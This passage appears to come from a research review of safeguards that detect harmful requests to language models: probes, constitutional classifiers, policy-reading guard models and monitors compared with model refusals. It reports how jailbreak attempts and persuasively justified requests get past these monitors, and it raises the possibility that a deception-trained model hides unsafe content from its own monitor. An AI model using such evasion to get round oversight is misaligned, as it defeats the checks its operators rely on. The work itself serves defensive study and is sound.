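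In Gemma's activations, the mean-difference directions for different sources of attacks were almost at right angles without the added text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90. Researchers also tested how well a direction learned from all sources but one separated the remaining source from harmless inputs. Adding any text raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. A model can therefore seem to have one direction of harm or several, depending on where a researcher reads its activations.

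The label names matter when an operator can accept only a few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Llama probe detected an average of 30.9% of attacks with no added instruction, 22.5% with an instruction that used the labels "A" and "B", and 50.5% with one that used "malicious" and "benign". The A/B instruction made the probe worse at a threshold an operator might choose, even though it improved the overall ranking. The Gemma probe improved with both instructions, and the Qwen probe improved little with either.

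Even in the best of these Llama results, half of the attacks go undetected. Prompted probing also relies on the monitored model to help monitor itself. Unlike an ordinary probe, it asks the model a question, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a model whose training had rewarded deception might respond by hiding unsafe content.

### Examples generated from written rules

A developer can describe in words what a detector should block and allow, and have a language model write the training examples, instead of collecting harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" made up of lists of forbidden and permitted content. For a classifier meant to block help with chemical weapons, the forbidden list included obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining school chemistry. A language model generated requests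 and answers for each category, which the researchers then varied by translation, paraphrase and other changes that kept the meaning.

This variety should prevent shortcuts such as sentence form, as long as forbidden and permitted requests both appear in every form.

The classifiers were tested on 5,681 attempts to bypass the safeguards of a version of Claude, all using techniques or transformations absent from the varied training examples. The model blocked more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. But all the attempts were meant to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result is evidence of generalization to new forms of a known harm, not to new harms.

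The classifiers were meant to recognise only harms involving chemical weapons, leaving the rest to other safeguards. To teach them this, the permitted list even included making a fake ID and planning an assassination. Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers learned this narrow definition better from a model that had not yet been trained to be harmless, probably because that training instils a different definition of harm.

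Training on examples generated from the permitted list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Without those examples, robustness was much lower, even though the training data still included ordinary harmless text. This is probably because harmless chemistry questions then scored higher. Keeping false alarms within the limit required a higher threshold, which let more attacks through.

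On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. On chemistry questions, the false-alarm rate rose with difficulty, from 1.5% on MMLU, a general collection, to 26% on GPQA, a much harder one.

This resembles what peak shift predicts, that a classifier whose safe examples are school chemistry questions should rate harmless expert questions as especially dangerous. The permitted list contained many everyday and school topics, but also some advanced ones, such as nanomaterials. Sharma and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the classifiers didn't understand difficult chemistry well enough. They found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of robustness, which supports their explanation. Changing only the difficulty of the permitted examples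 would test the peak-shift explanation.

Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That is about 500 false alarms per million harmless conversations, compared with 3,800 at the earlier system's rate. The later system also judges each answer together with the request that led to it and combines a probe with a separate classifier, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better training data.

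*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, applies written rules to a much wider range of harms. Its rules have 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. The examples cover 46 languages, with harmful and harmless requests in each. Across seven test collections, the smaller of its two guard models missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. It averaged an F1 of 90.9, higher than every other open guard model tested, including some more than 30 times its size.

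The result is encouraging for a model of 0.8 billion parameters because these tests are broad. But the competing models differ in base model, training method and data, so the comparison can't measure how much the paired examples contributed.

### Guard models that read the rules

A classifier trained from written rules needs retraining when the rules change. A guard model that takes its rules as input, as Llama Guard does, can avoid this retraining. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained such models and published DynaBench, a collection of examples for training and testing others.

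A detector can be given a list of harm categories without learning to follow it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and evaluated each Llama Guard model within a single set of categories. A model could do well on such a test by memorising the usual categories and ignoring the list.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test of whether a guard model uses the policy it is given. The model sees the same image under two policies, one that allows it and one that forbids it, and the pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it would get exactly half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

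Guard models can be trained on examples whose labels change with the policy. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on 10,939 examples with policies of one to 100 rules. Some examples kept an AI agent's behaviour the same and changed the policy, while others did the reverse. *SingGuard* (2026) also trains with policy-dependent labels, and lets operators narrow a rule, widen it or add a new one.

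The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard judged 89.3% of examples correctly in its own test collection but only 71.8% in DynaBench, an outside collection where its error rate was more than two and a half times as high. DynaBench may be harder, but the drop resembles the one Fomin found in probes tested on a new dataset. A guard model that can take any rule as input may still apply rules from a new source less reliably.

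Some models read descriptions of their categories but are not claimed to handle new ones. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter model that reads the names and descriptions of its labels. Its average F1 on harmful prompts was 87.7, close to the 89.4 scored by the best of the much larger models. Operators can choose which of its supported categories to check, but good results on those categories are not evidence that it could detect a new one from a description.

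### Treating novelty as a warning

Written rules help only with hazards that someone has described, at least in general terms. For other hazards, a detector could treat unfamiliarity as a warning. Some animals do this, and biologists call their fear of new things neophobia. Zebrafish, for example, feared an unfamiliar predator's odour only after repeated exposure to alarm chemicals.

In a simple artificial example, a novelty alarm measures how far an input's activations are from those of the nearest training example. The earlier probe, with safe example (1, 0, 0) and harmful example (2, 1, 0), gave a new hazard at (0, 0, 5) a score of 0 and let it pass. The hazard is 5.1 units from the nearest example, while the two examples are 1.4 units apart, so an alarm set at 3 units would flag it.

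The alarm would also flag a harmless request at (1, 0, 5), perhaps one in an unfamiliar language. It would miss a harmful request at (1.2, 0.1, 0) because it is so close to the safe example. Distance from the training data doesn't distinguish harmful unfamiliar inputs from harmless ones, and some harmful inputs are close to that data.

False alarms would probably be common. Fomin found that activations usually reveal which dataset an input came from, so harmless requests from a new source may look unfamiliar too.

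A novelty alarm is also more useful where danger is common, which may explain why only the zebrafish from dangerous surroundings reacted. If an alarm goes off for half of all dangers and 1% of harmless things, 85% of its alarms are correct when one encounter in ten is dangerous, but only 0.5% are correct when one in 10,000 is. Even when danger is that rare, a chatbot's operator could use the alarm to choose which requests to examine more closely.

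### Does a monitor catch more than the model refuses?

A monitor is most useful when it catches harmful requests that the chatbot would otherwise answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared monitors with the refusals of 15 language models on 2,248 reworded requests. Some harmful requests had misspellings or a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones contained violent or criminal-sounding words.

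A monitor can look better than the model's own refusals because it raises more false alarms. One probe, with its threshold set on ordinary harmless requests, caught 72% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, while the models refused 4.5% of them. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused.

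The table gives the median detection rate across the 15 models. Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Text classifier that uses no activations from the model | 32.7% |
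| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Jev, given a written definition of harm | 66.8% |

Moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply nearly doubled its detection rate. By that point the model is about to answer or refuse, so the activations may reflect its decision and not an independent judgement of harm.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether Latent Guard's scores follow each model's own decisions, using requests that one of two models refused and the other answered. If the scores depended only on the request, they would rank these requests in the same order for both models. An AUROC of 0.7 for predicting the first model's refusals would then mean 0.3 for the second, because the second refused exactly the requests that the first answered, and the two values would add up to 1. Any excess over 1 measures how far the scores follow each model's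 own decisions.

The excess was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply, compared with 0.49 for the model's probability of beginning its reply with a refusal. The later reading therefore mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. It catches more than the refusals because it also detects cases where the model nearly refused.

The effect of training on more examples of harm supports this interpretation. A linear probe trained on 100 examples per class and read just before the reply caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusals did, but with 2,000 examples per class it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals. The additional examples apparently moved the probe away from the refusal decision.

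The comparison is strict in one respect: it tests a monitor as a replacement for refusals, whereas an operator would normally keep the refusals and add the monitor. Latent Guard, read just before the reply, flagged about 18% of the harmful requests that models answered, so adding it would catch roughly 12 more of every 100 harmful requests. It could also raise the false alarm rate from 4.5% to up to 9%.

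Many of those extra catches would prevent little harm, however. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Another language model classified 135 of the replies to harmful requests that they had counted as answers, and labelled only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised answers, or refused without using a phrase on the list.

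Monitors are more useful where models rarely refuse harmful requests. The models refused 64.8% of harmful requests with changed spelling or style, but only 4.7% of those with a persuasive justification. Most of the monitors caught more of the persuasive requests than the models refused, and the best monitor reading at the end of the request caught up to 26%.

Training examples also strongly affected how probes handled alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class had seen many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests of this kind, the share of harmful requests caught by the linear probe read at the end of the request was 47 percentage points higher than the share the models refused. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of attempts to bypass safeguards,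 while the models refused 4%. The probe had learned the contrast in its training examples, and its false alarms shifted to a kind of harmless request that those examples didn't cover well.

Jev, TypeSafe's commercial model, did much better than any of the probes. It takes a written definition of harm and a few fixed examples, then returns a probability that the request is harmful. It flagged 52% of the harmful requests that models had answered. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's size or training data, so it's impossible to tell how much of this success comes from the written definition. Adding a persuasive justification made Jev miss 46% of the harmful requests it had caught in their plain form.
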